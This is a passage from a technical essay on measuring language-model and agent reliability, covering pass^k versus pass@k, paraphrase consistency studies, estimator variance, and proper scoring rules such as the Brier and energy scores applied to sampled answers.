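| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

The published pass^20 figures appear to mix two calculations, so it is fairer to compare models by the number of tasks they passed every time. Li and colleagues use the shortcut because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than *k* successes and so hardly separates weak models. With the shortcut, a task that a model passed 19 times out of 20 still scores 0.36. Kimi-K3 passed only 13.4% of the tasks every time, and near misses account for the rest of its 17.60% score. The figure for Claude Opus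 5 is exactly 241 out of 507, so it appears to include only tasks the model passed every time.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same single-answer accuracy, but Astra is more consistent. It passed some attempts and failed others on a quarter of the tasks, compared with four-fifths for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3's chance of passing still varies widely between tasks. It passed 68 tasks 20 times in a row, but if it had a 57% chance on every task, it would almost certainly not have done so on any.

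If every attempt could be checked perfectly and failed attempts had no consequences, Kimi-K3 would be the better choice, because it solved 476 tasks at least once, while Astra solved 360. Neither condition is likely to hold in an office. Across 12 models, 81% of failed attempts ended normally after the agent had called a tool that changes records, so someone reading only the conversation would seldom have noticed the failure. Outside a benchmark, a second attempt would also start with any changes the first had made to the records.

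Some failures in otherwise perfect records may not be the agent's fault. Technical errors count as failures, and the simulated user words its replies differently from run to run and occasionally makes things up. In a large sample, two AI judges flagged 6.3% of its messages as unsupported or contradictory, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. A score that requires 20 successes magnifies such problems. If outside errors spoil 1% of attempts, a flawless agent will pass all 20 only 82% of the time.

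Other benchmarks show similar gaps with fewer attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' pass^3 scores are a half to a third of their pass@3 scores. In one set of repeated runs in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once, but only 12 of them passed all five times. The highest pass^3 in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) is 78.8%, for Claude Opus 5 on 17 tasks.

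A model's average score can rise because it solves new tasks or because it more often solves tasks it already solved sometimes. Milletarì and Kundu compare the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely. Its single-answer accuracy on Thinkingbox rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and its estimated pass^5 and pass^20 also rose. The changes in pass@5 and pass@20 were too small to distinguish from chance. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks but fell on 126, which the average doesn't show, though many of these changes are small enough to be noise.

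### Requiring every phrasing to be right

Repeating a prompt can't reveal contradictions that appear only when someone rewords it. Suppose that, for each of the ten questions in the running example, a model always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another. It covers both answers without any randomness, so it gets at least one wording right for all ten questions and both wordings right for none. Its average accuracy is 50%.

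*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to 13 models, using questions from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. Each model answered each phrasing once, with random sampling turned off.

GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases under instructions to make a particular change, such as reordering clauses, using synonyms or adopting a casual tone, without changing the meaning. A program discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the remaining versions asked for the same information. A second model, built to detect whether one sentence implies another, also had to classify the original and the paraphrase as implying each other. Five people checked about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed that the meaning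 was the same in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Any-phrasing accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording, and every-phrasing accuracy is the share that it gets right in all of them. They correspond to pass@k and pass^k, with phrasings in place of samples. These are some of the results on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Any phrasing | Every phrasing |
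|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7% | 38.6% | 63.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 81.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 69.8% |

Average scores moved little across the study, typically by 0 to 5 percentage points and never by more than 7.3. But on up to 23% of questions, a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across all wordings. Gains and losses largely canceled out. In this comparison, Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, went from right to wrong on 18 of 129 MATH-500 questions and from wrong to right on 12. Its accuracy fell by less than five points, although 30 results had changed.

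An answer's label can change without affecting whether the answer is right. On the factual benchmarks, graders labelled each answer right, wrong or not attempted. Qwen3-1.7B had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA for the original wording and for the most common result, but the label differed between the two on 89 of 385 questions. The model lost 22 right answers, gained 22 others, and switched between wrong and not attempted on the remaining 45.

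The same caution applies to the finding that up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. Some of these conflicts are between an answer and a refusal. But the published counts may be too low. GPT-4.1 was right on some but not all wordings of 27% of TruthfulQA questions, and every such set must contain a conflict, yet the paper reports conflicts in only 21%. The highest rates, 23% and 47%, both come from small Qwen3 models. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result for 9% of questions.

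Faghih and colleagues interpret any-phrasing accuracy as the knowledge a model has but doesn't reliably retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess correctly when it can write any answer. This is convincing for an obscure date, but less so for a question with two plausible answers or a math problem whose answer is probably a small whole number. Any-phrasing accuracy rewards covering several possible answers, as pass@k does, so it needs the same comparison with guessing.

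Their attempt to recover the hidden knowledge suggests that guessing affects the results. They asked seven models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six then gave more right answers. But GPT-3.5's right answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Most of the change came from GPT-3.5 answering questions it had previously declined, and a smaller share of its answers was right than before. GPT-4.1 did better, with right answers rising from 39.4% to 41.8% and wrong ones almost unchanged.

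A paraphrase that slightly changes a question's meaning can also make a model look unstable when it has correctly answered the changed question. To test this, the researchers required a second judge, GPT-5, to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, which raised agreement with the human checkers from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The share of questions with a changed result stayed about the same for weak models, but fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Flawed paraphrases may therefore have caused a good part of the apparent instability of accurate models on GSM8K.

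All 13 models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 3 and Qwen3, are old by now, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally more stable. Even Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which had the best TruthfulQA result in the study, scored 18 points lower when it had to answer every phrasing of a question correctly than when one correct phrasing was enough.

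### Stable failure and the choice of k

A model that is always wrong is perfectly stable. On SimpleQA, Qwen2.5-7B's result changed with the wording on only 1.8% of questions, compared with 13.9% for GPT-4.1. But Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.4% of the questions correctly and declined nearly all the others, while GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, deliberately build this property into their measure to separate consistency from ability. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency *p*, their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady model above scores 1 and the erratic one 0.04. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

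Pass^k gives no credit for consistent failure, but a value near zero doesn't show whether an agent always fails or only sometimes fails. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one type of task. The paper reports that the failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so retrying would have helped little. An agent that succeeded on exactly two of three attempts at every task would also have a measured pass^3 of zero.

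The score also depends on *k*. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^20 of 82% and a pass^100 of 37%. As *k* grows without limit, only the tasks on which success is certain still count. A pass^3 from one benchmark is not comparable to a pass^20 from another, and every-phrasing accuracy has the same problem if one question has more paraphrases than another. A sensible *k* is the number of times in a row that someone will depend on the system. For a person who asks once, *k* is 1 and pass^k equals single-answer accuracy.

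### Estimates from few samples

Pass^k is also harder to estimate than the average. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimate for one task:

sum over *r* from 1 to *k* of [C(*k*, *r*) × C(*n* − *k*, *k* − *r*) / C(*n*, *k*)] × (*p*^(2*k* − *r*) − *p*^(2*k*)).

The fraction is the chance that two random sets of *k* samples share exactly *r* samples. The variance arises because overlapping sets tend to succeed or fail together. For a task with *p* = 0.9, the standard error of pass^5 is 0.49 with five samples and 0.23 with 20. With the same 20 samples, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 0.07.

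Averaging over many tasks reduces these errors, but a tester has to keep two kinds of uncertainty apart. One comes from the limited number of samples per task, and the other from having tested only some of the tasks that matter. With *M* tasks and *n* samples of each, the variance of average accuracy is

(variance of *p* across tasks + average of *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) / *M*.

More samples shrink only the second term. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, this formula gives a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as if they came from 400 separate tasks gives 0.025, about a third as large.

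The steady and erratic models are the two extremes of this formula. On 100 tasks with 20 samples each, the steady model's average has a standard error of 0.049 and the erratic model's 0.011. Repeating the steady model's tasks adds no information, because the model does the same thing every time. These standard errors assume the benchmark is a random sample from a larger population of tasks. If someone cares only about those 100 tasks, the steady model's average has no uncertainty.

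Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) offer a Bayesian alternative in *Don't Pass@k*. Before seeing any results, they treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *c* successes in *n* trials, the estimated rate for a question is (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so five successes out of five give 0.86 instead of 1. They average these estimates over the questions and compute an interval that probably contains the true average. They advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

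With 11 models on one set of competition mathematics problems, the Bayesian ranking took about 44 trials per question on average to settle, while the pass@k rankings took about 70. In a simulation with known success rates, the Bayesian ranking also approached the true order faster than pass^k did. However, average accuracy defined the true order, and the Bayesian score always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show that pass^k is a bad measure of repeatability. In the long run, the Bayesian ranking can't separate the steady model from the erratic one, because their averages are equal.

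We can estimate pass^k with the same Bayesian assumption, that all success rates are equally likely. After *n* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next *k* trials all succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). A task passed 20 times out of 20 has only a 51% chance of passing the next 20. This is probably too pessimistic for a model like Claude Opus 5, whose perfect records on almost half of the Thinkingbox tasks don't fit the assumption. Still, it shows that a perfect record in three or five trials is weak evidence that a model will keep succeeding.

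A tester can compare two versions of an agent by looking at how results change on individual tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves always, sometimes or never. It then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that enter or leave the "always" group, to check whether the difference between the number entering and the number leaving is larger than chance would explain.

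### Whether agents have become more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran the models as agents on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. In further runs, they reworded the instructions or made the tools fail. Their overall score combined consistency, robustness to such changes and how well the agents' stated confidence matched their results. It improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on the others. Models still varied a lot in how sensitive they were to rewording, although the latest ones were generally a little better.

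Pass^k may still have risen. When an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it 80% of the time, its consistency score as defined by Rabanser and colleagues falls from 1 to 0.36, while its pass^5 rises from 0 to 0.33. A model that starts to solve harder tasks can therefore look less consistent at first. They also find that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and suggest that this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

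Thinkingbox includes newer models, and its counts suggest a larger change. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 285 tasks at least once and 25% of those every time, while Claude Opus 5 passed 401 at least once and 60% of those every time. Progress wasn't steady, since GPT-5.6-sol passed fewer tasks every time than the earlier GPT-5.4. The sharpest contrast is between GPT-5.2, which passed 430 tasks at least once but only 44 every time, and GPT-6 Astra, which passed 360 at least once and 231 every time. Pass@20 fell from 85% to 71%, while the number of tasks passed every time grew about fivefold. All of these results come from one benchmark with one set of tools.

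## Proper scoring rules applied to a model's samples

Pass^k favors a model that always gives its most likely answer, while pass@k with a large *k* favors one that gives every plausible answer about equally often. A strictly proper scoring rule favors a model that gives each answer as often as that answer is right.

A scoring rule takes a probability distribution *P* over the possible answers and the answer *y* that turns out to be true, and returns a number *S*(*P*, *y*). Suppose a forecaster believes that the true answer follows the distribution *Q*. If the forecaster reports *P*, the score they expect is the average of *S*(*P*, *y*) over answers *y* drawn from *Q*, written *S*(*P*, *Q*). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat higher scores as better and call a rule proper if

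*S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≥ *S*(*P*, *Q*) for all *P* and *Q*.

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *P* = *Q*. Under a proper rule, no report has a better expected score than the honest one, but other reports can tie with it unless the rule is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". They credit John McCarthy with first stating it clearly in 1956.

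Single-answer accuracy is not proper. For one question it equals *P*(*y*), the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and we saw earlier that its expected value is highest when the model always gives the most likely answer. The Brier score corrects this by subtracting a second term:

*B*(*P*, *y*) = 2*P*(*y*) − Σ *P*(*x*)²,

where the sum runs over all possible answers *x*. This is 1 minus the squared distance between *P* and complete certainty in *y*, so it runs from 1 for certainty in the right answer to −1 for certainty in a wrong one. If *y* follows *Q*, the expected score is

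2 Σ *Q*(*x*)*P*(*x*) − Σ *P*(*x*)² = Σ *Q*(*x*)² − Σ (*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*))².

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is zero if *P* = *Q* and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. For yes-or-no questions, many writers use (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and lower scores are better. Doubling that score and subtracting the result from 1 gives the version used here.

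The logarithmic score is log *P*(*y*). A forecaster who believes *Q* but reports *P* lowers their expected score by Σ *Q*(*x*) log(*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)), which is zero only if *P* and *Q* are the same, so this score is strictly proper too. Language models usually learn by maximizing it on their training text. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that it suits this purpose because it is the only strictly proper rule that depends only on the probability of the text that occurred, so training doesn't require considering every other possible text.

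The logarithmic score works less well with samples. The probability of an answer is the total probability of all the texts that express it, which a tester can't add up. Estimating it from samples is risky because a right answer that never appears gets an estimated probability of zero and a score of minus infinity, which makes the average for the whole test minus infinity too.

### Two samples are enough for the Brier score

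A tester who sees only samples can still estimate the Brier score without bias. For each question, draw two independent answers *x*₁ and *x*₂. Give one point for each answer that matches the truth, and take one point away if the answers match each other:

[*x*₁ = *y*] + [*x*₂ = *y*] − [*x*₁ = *x*₂],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Each sample matches the truth with probability *P*(*y*), so the first two brackets add up to 2*P*(*y*) on average. Both samples are answer *x* with probability *P*(*x*)², so they match each other with probability Σ *P*(*x*)². Subtracting gives 2*P*(*y*) − Σ *P*(*x*)², the Brier score of the distribution the samples came from.

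Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used this estimator in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* to score a model that generates several tokens at once and can't report their probabilities. They compared two samples from the model with the actual next text, for stretches of one, two, three and four tokens. Their metric, BrierLM, is the geometric mean of the four average scores, multiplied by 100. They also computed BrierLM for ordinary language models, whose logarithmic score they could calculate directly. The two measures ranked the models and training checkpoints almost identically. Their rank correlation was −0.991, which is negative because the logarithmic score was reported as a loss, where lower is better.

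Only four results are possible for one question:

| The two samples | Score |
|---|---|
| Both right | 1 |
| One right, one wrong | 1 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 0 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | −1 |

As the table shows, the two-sample score equals the pass@2 result, minus 1 if the samples agree on a wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong samples always agree, so the Brier score equals 2 × pass@2 − 1. That is why probability matching was the best strategy for pass@2 on the ten questions.

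With more than two samples, a tester can average the score over all pairs. If seven of ten samples are "yes" and the correct answer is "yes", 48 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, so the score is 2 × 0.7 − 48/90, or about 0.87. Putting the observed shares of 0.7 and 0.3 straight into the Brier formula gives 0.82. This method counts each sample as agreeing with itself, so it gives models whose answers vary too low a score on average. With only two samples per question, it would give the matching model an expected 0.37 on the ten questions and the constant "yes" 0.40, reversing their true order.

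The samples must also be independent. If a model has its first answer in context when it gives the second, it can answer "yes" and then "no", and score 1 on every yes-or-no question whatever the correct answer is. A tester can create the same problem by accident by drawing one sample from each of two wordings of a question. The model from the previous section, which always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other, would then get a perfect score. Choosing a wording at random for each sample scores the mixture of answers across wordings, and gives this model 0.50, the same as a coin flip. Choosing one wording at random and drawing both samples from it scores the answers to each wording separately, and gives 0, the average of 0.40 for always "yes" and −0.40 for always "no".

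### Which contradictions the score rewards

For the ten questions that the model can't tell apart, *Q* is 70% "yes" and 30% "no". If the model answers "yes" with probability *q*, its expected Brier score is 0.58 − 2(*q* − 0.7)².

| How the model answers | Brier score when the truth is "yes" | When it is "no" | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −∞ |
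| "Yes" 70% of the time | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| "Yes" 52% of the time | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.52 | −0.68 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The model that says "yes" 52% of the time has the best pass@10 but a worse Brier score than the matching model, because the Brier score penalizes excess covering. The matching model contradicts itself in 42% of pairs of samples, yet its Brier score is 0.18 better than that of the model that always says "yes". A proper score doesn't penalize contradiction if the answers vary as much as the model's real uncertainty justifies.

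The score can favor models that vary too much. Any model that says "yes" between 40% and 100% of the time beats the constant "yes". A model that says "yes" 45% of the time usually gives the less likely answer and is right on only 48% of the questions, yet it scores about 0.46. The constant "yes" scores badly because its unanimous samples are counted as certainty, and it is wrong on three questions. A user who reads a single answer might not take it as certain, and would be right more often with the constant "yes".

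According to *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation for the forecast-evaluation package scoringrules, such rules discourage hedging. Hedging here means reporting probabilities that differ from one's beliefs. A proper rule still requires anyone who is unsure to allow for several outcomes. A model could do this without contradicting itself by replying "70% likely yes" every time. The Brier score for that stated probability would also be 0.58.

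With more than two answers, the Brier score and pass@2 no longer agree. In the earlier question, the three answers have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being right. The best model for pass@2 never gives the third answer and has a Brier score of 0.44. A model that matches the chances exactly scores 0.46, the best model for pass@10 scores 0.39, and a model that always gives the first answer scores 0.20.

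*FutureSim* (2026), a test of AI forecasting agents, includes a worked example of a forecast that contains the right answer but scores poorly. The hypothetical forecast is for the winner of Super Bowl LX, the American football final that the Seattle Seahawks won in February 2026. It gives the Kansas City Chiefs 55%, Seattle 15% and two other teams smaller shares. A grader who only checked whether the winner was on the list would give full credit. The forecast's Brier score is below 0, and a forecaster who gave no probabilities at all would score 0.

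Some real models come close to matching. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to four sets of questions from open models with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, meaning that if the most common answer made up about 70% of the samples, it was right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training on the logarithmic score produces this calibration, because a model could easily improve its score by removing any mismatch it can detect. Later training with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, as did reasoning step by step before answering.

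Calibration is a weaker standard than a good Brier score. The matching model is perfectly calibrated on the ten questions, since its most common answer makes up 70% of samples and is right 70% of the time. A model that could tell the questions apart and answered all ten correctly would also be calibrated, but would score 1 instead of 0.58.

### Numbers and paths

Exact matches are of little use when answers are numbers. If a quantity turns out to be 5, a sample of 4.9 should earn more than a sample of 50. The energy score therefore uses distances. Shen, Meinshausen and Zhang (2025), in *Reverse Markov Learning*, write it as

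½ E‖*X* − *X*′‖ − E‖*X* − *y*‖,

where *X* and *X*′ are independent samples from the model, ‖·‖ is the distance between two points and E is the average over samples. Higher is better. The second term rewards samples close to the truth and, as *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) points out, would by itself favor putting every sample on one point. The first term rewards spread. Together they make the true distribution the unique best one. The same formula works for predicted paths if the tester turns each path into one long list of coordinates.

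If the distance between two answers is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they differ, twice the energy score equals the Brier score minus 1. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) places both in a family called kernel scores, which compare samples in pairs. The logarithmic score is not a kernel score.

Suppose a car at a junction goes straight with probability 0.7 and turns with probability 0.3, and the two possible end points are 10 meters apart. A model that always predicts "straight" has an expected energy score of −3.0. One that predicts each outcome half the time gets −2.5, and one that matches the true probabilities gets the best score, −2.1. A model that places every sample halfway between the end points gets −5.0. Thiede and Brahma's analysis suggests that best-of-N error would reward a more even split as *N* grows.

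With *M* samples, the fair form of the score is

(1 / (2*M*(*M* − 1))) Σ ‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖ − (1/*M*) Σ ‖*xᵢ* − *y*‖,

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different samples. *STIPP* (2026) uses this form to evaluate weather forecasts for the French Alps. Suppose the samples are 2, 4 and 9 and the truth is 5. The samples are 2.67 from the truth on average and 4.67 from one another, so the score is 4.67/2 − 2.67, or about −0.33. An uncorrected version divides by 2*M*² instead, as if each sample were also paired with itself, and gives −1.11.

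For single numbers, the energy score is called the continuous ranked probability score, which meteorologists use widely. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the uncorrected form of this score rewards overconfident forecasts and that the corrected, or "fair", form requires independent samples. By contrast, *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) found that the standard form of the logarithmic score for small sets of weather forecasts favors too much spread. The correction in that paper is exact only for forecasts that follow a bell curve.

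A strictly proper score identifies the best distribution, but a model trained on it may not learn that distribution. In *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, Raeth and Ludwig (2026) show that the fair energy score is strictly proper for every number of samples. They also trained models on artificial data whose outcomes fell into two clusters, one containing 40% of the outcomes. Models trained on the energy score alone gave that cluster too little probability. Raeth and Ludwig attribute such errors to limited data, limited model capacity and imperfect optimization.

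### Deciding when two answers are the same

Computing the two-sample Brier score for a question requires judging whether each answer matches the truth and whether the two answers match each other. These judgments are easy for "yes" and "no" but hard for free text. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same thing in context but have no words in common. One model gave two birthplaces for Richard Feynman, "Queens, New York" and "New York City", which could count as one answer or two depending on how much detail the question requires.

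The score falls if the tester fails to recognize a right answer. It rises from −1 to 0 if the tester fails to recognize that two wrong answers are the same, so a model could gain by wording the same wrong answer differently each time.

A judge's separate verdicts can also contradict each other. If the judge decides that both samples match the truth but not each other, the score is 2, although no Brier score can exceed 1. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu et al., 2026) handles such conflicts by grouping the answers. Each answer in turn joins the first group whose first member it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none. If a tester puts the correct answer first, every answer that matches it joins the same group, and scores of 2 can't occur. The groups of wrong answers may still depend on the order.

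Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both become "Paris". A program then compares these answers. This guarantees consistent groups, which judging replies in pairs does not, but it still fails if the second model writes the same answer in two ways.

Another approach is to measure similarity in degrees, as *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023) does by applying kernel scores to generated text. But similar answers aren't necessarily equivalent, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are similar but different answers to a question about Australia's capital, and both are wrong. The similarity measure must also meet a mathematical condition for the score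 to be proper, and ratings from a language model may not meet it.

The tester should check any method on a sample of real answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compares automatic groups with human ones, pair by pair. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) counts the questions on which a group contains both right and wrong answers. Judges can be fairly reliable. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, a small judge model's accuracy differed from a much larger one's by 1.4% on average. Even so, if 1.4% of verdicts were wrong, the three verdicts per question could move the average score by up to 0.04, and the matching model beats the best model for pass@10 by only 0.06.

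### How many questions a test needs

On a yes-or-no question, the two-sample score is always 1 or −1, so its variance is 1 minus the square of its mean. The matching model's variance is 0.66, so a single question provides almost no evidence. Suppose a tester wants the expected difference between two models to be twice its standard error, and gives both models the same questions, 70% of which have the answer "yes". With two samples per question, the tester needs about 100 questions to distinguish the matching model from the model that always says "yes", about 880 to distinguish it from the coin flip, and about 1,300 to distinguish it from the model that says "yes" 52% of the time.

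Drawing more samples per question reduces the number of questions needed, but only down to a limit. The last comparison needs about 1,300 questions with two samples each, about 270 with ten, and about 100 with an unlimited number. The first two options use almost the same total number of samples (about 2,600 and 2,700), so the choice between them depends on whether new questions or new samples are harder to get.

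These numbers are calculated as if the questions were unrelated. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) uses 162 answers from only nine families of questions, each with translations and repeats. To compute error bars for differences in Brier score, it resamples whole families rather than individual answers. Treating the 162 answers as independent would probably make the results look more certain than they are.

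The mix of questions also affects the average score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers 50 questions with a 50% chance of "yes" and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these base rates has an average Brier score of 0.70 on the scale used here. Predicting only the rare events perfectly raises the average to 0.75, while predicting only the other questions perfectly raises it to 0.95. The average is therefore a poor measure of skill at predicting rare events.

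Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. Forecasters often try to fix this with a skill score, which rescales the score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

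### When the answer key leaves no uncertainty

Unlike the result of a future football match, the answers to most benchmark questions are already settled, and the key gives each correct answer a probability of 1. A proper score can still favor a model that divides its probability between answers, because the best forecast depends on what the forecaster can know. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that a rule is proper if and only if the forecaster who reports the probabilities of the outcomes given the available information always gets the best expected score. A model that can't tell the ten questions apart has the same information each time, so its best distribution is 70% "yes" and 30% "no".

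A better-informed model can score higher, up to 1 if it knows every answer. The Brier score can't show whether a model's answers vary because nobody could know the answer or because the model failed to learn something others know. In the second case, varying its answers in proportion to its uncertainty is the best the model can do only until it learns more.

Some answer keys leave out real uncertainty. Suppose that on each of ten disputed questions, seven out of ten experts say "yes" and three say "no". A key that records the majority view tests whether a model can identify that view. The correct answer is then always "yes", so a model that always says "yes" scores 1.00 and a model that reproduces the experts' split scores 0.82. To test whether a model's answers vary as much as the experts' do, the key can instead record the view of one expert chosen at random for each question. The expected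 scores are then 0.40 for the first model and 0.58 for the second. One recorded view per question is enough because a proper scoring rule needs only a single outcome from the true distribution each time.

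## Scoring the average of several answers or each answer alone

In the stock-tip swindle, half of the investors received a letter predicting that the index would rise, and the other half received one predicting that it would fall. The average of all the letters is a 50% chance of a rise, which is a sensible forecast for one week of trading, but no investor received that forecast.

A Brier score computed from a model's samples can hide the same problem. The matching model, which says "yes" 70% of the time to ten questions it can't tell apart, has a Brier score of 0.58. That score is for the average of a great many answers, but a user who asks once gets a single "yes" or "no". If we treat that answer as completely certain, it scores 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. The matching model is right 58% of the time, so its answers score 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 on average. The model that always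 says "yes" scores 0.40 either way, which is lower than the matching model if the tester scores the average answer but higher if the tester scores each answer alone.

### The averaging identity

The gap between the two ways of scoring has an exact formula. Suppose that a model gives *n* reports on one question, *P*₁ to *Pₙ*, each of them a probability distribution over the possible answers, and let *P̄* be their average. The Brier score of a report is 2*P*(*y*) − Σ *P*(*x*)², where *y* is the right answer. The first term is linear, so its average over the reports is simply 2*P̄*(*y*). The second term is not, because the average of several squares exceeds the square of their average by the variance. Adding up these variances over all the answers gives

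*B*(*P̄*, *y*) = (1/*n*) Σ *B*(*Pᵢ*, *y*) + (1/*n*) Σ ‖*Pᵢ* − *P̄*‖²,

where ‖*Pᵢ* − *P̄*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions. The score of the average equals the average score plus the spread among the reports. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits the squared-error version to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in the 1990s.

Take an event with even odds, and a model that gives it a 95% chance in one run and a 5% chance in another:

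| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.995 | −0.805 | 0.095 |
| 5% | −0.805 | 0.995 | 0.095 |
| Average of the two, 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each report differs from the average by 0.45 on "yes" and by 0.45 on "no", so the spread is 2 × 0.45² = 0.405. Adding the spread to the reports' score of 0.095 gives the average's score of 0.50. The average is the best possible forecast, even though each report is almost worthless on its own.

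The spread doesn't depend on *y*, so a tester can compute it before anyone knows the answer. The average beats the typical report by 0.405 whether or not the event happens. For plain answers, the spread is the chance that two samples contradict each other. For the matching model, that chance is 0.42, which is the whole gap between 0.16 and 0.58.

The identity compares the average with the typical report, not with the best one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that a single run can beat the average by chance, as the 95% report does when the event happens. One forecaster may also be better than the rest. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the mean forecast of four models had a squared error of 0.219, worse than the best single model's 0.217.

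Other scores treat spread differently. Single-answer accuracy is linear in the reported probabilities, so averaging doesn't change it. Averaging does raise the logarithmic score. In the example above, the two reports score −1.52 on average and the 50% forecast scores −0.69, though in general the size of the gain depends on which answer is right.

The guarantee also requires a plain average of the probabilities. Some systems average the log-odds instead, which reduces the effect of a failed run. If four runs return 95% and a fifth fails and returns 50%, the plain average drops by about 9 percentage points and the log-odds average by only about 4. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* points out that the argument for the plain average doesn't apply to log-odds averages. Suppose two runs give chances of 99.9% and 60% to an event that doesn't happen. Their log-odds average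 is about 97.5%, which has a Brier score of −0.90, worse than the two runs' average score of −0.36.

### How much averaging gains in practice

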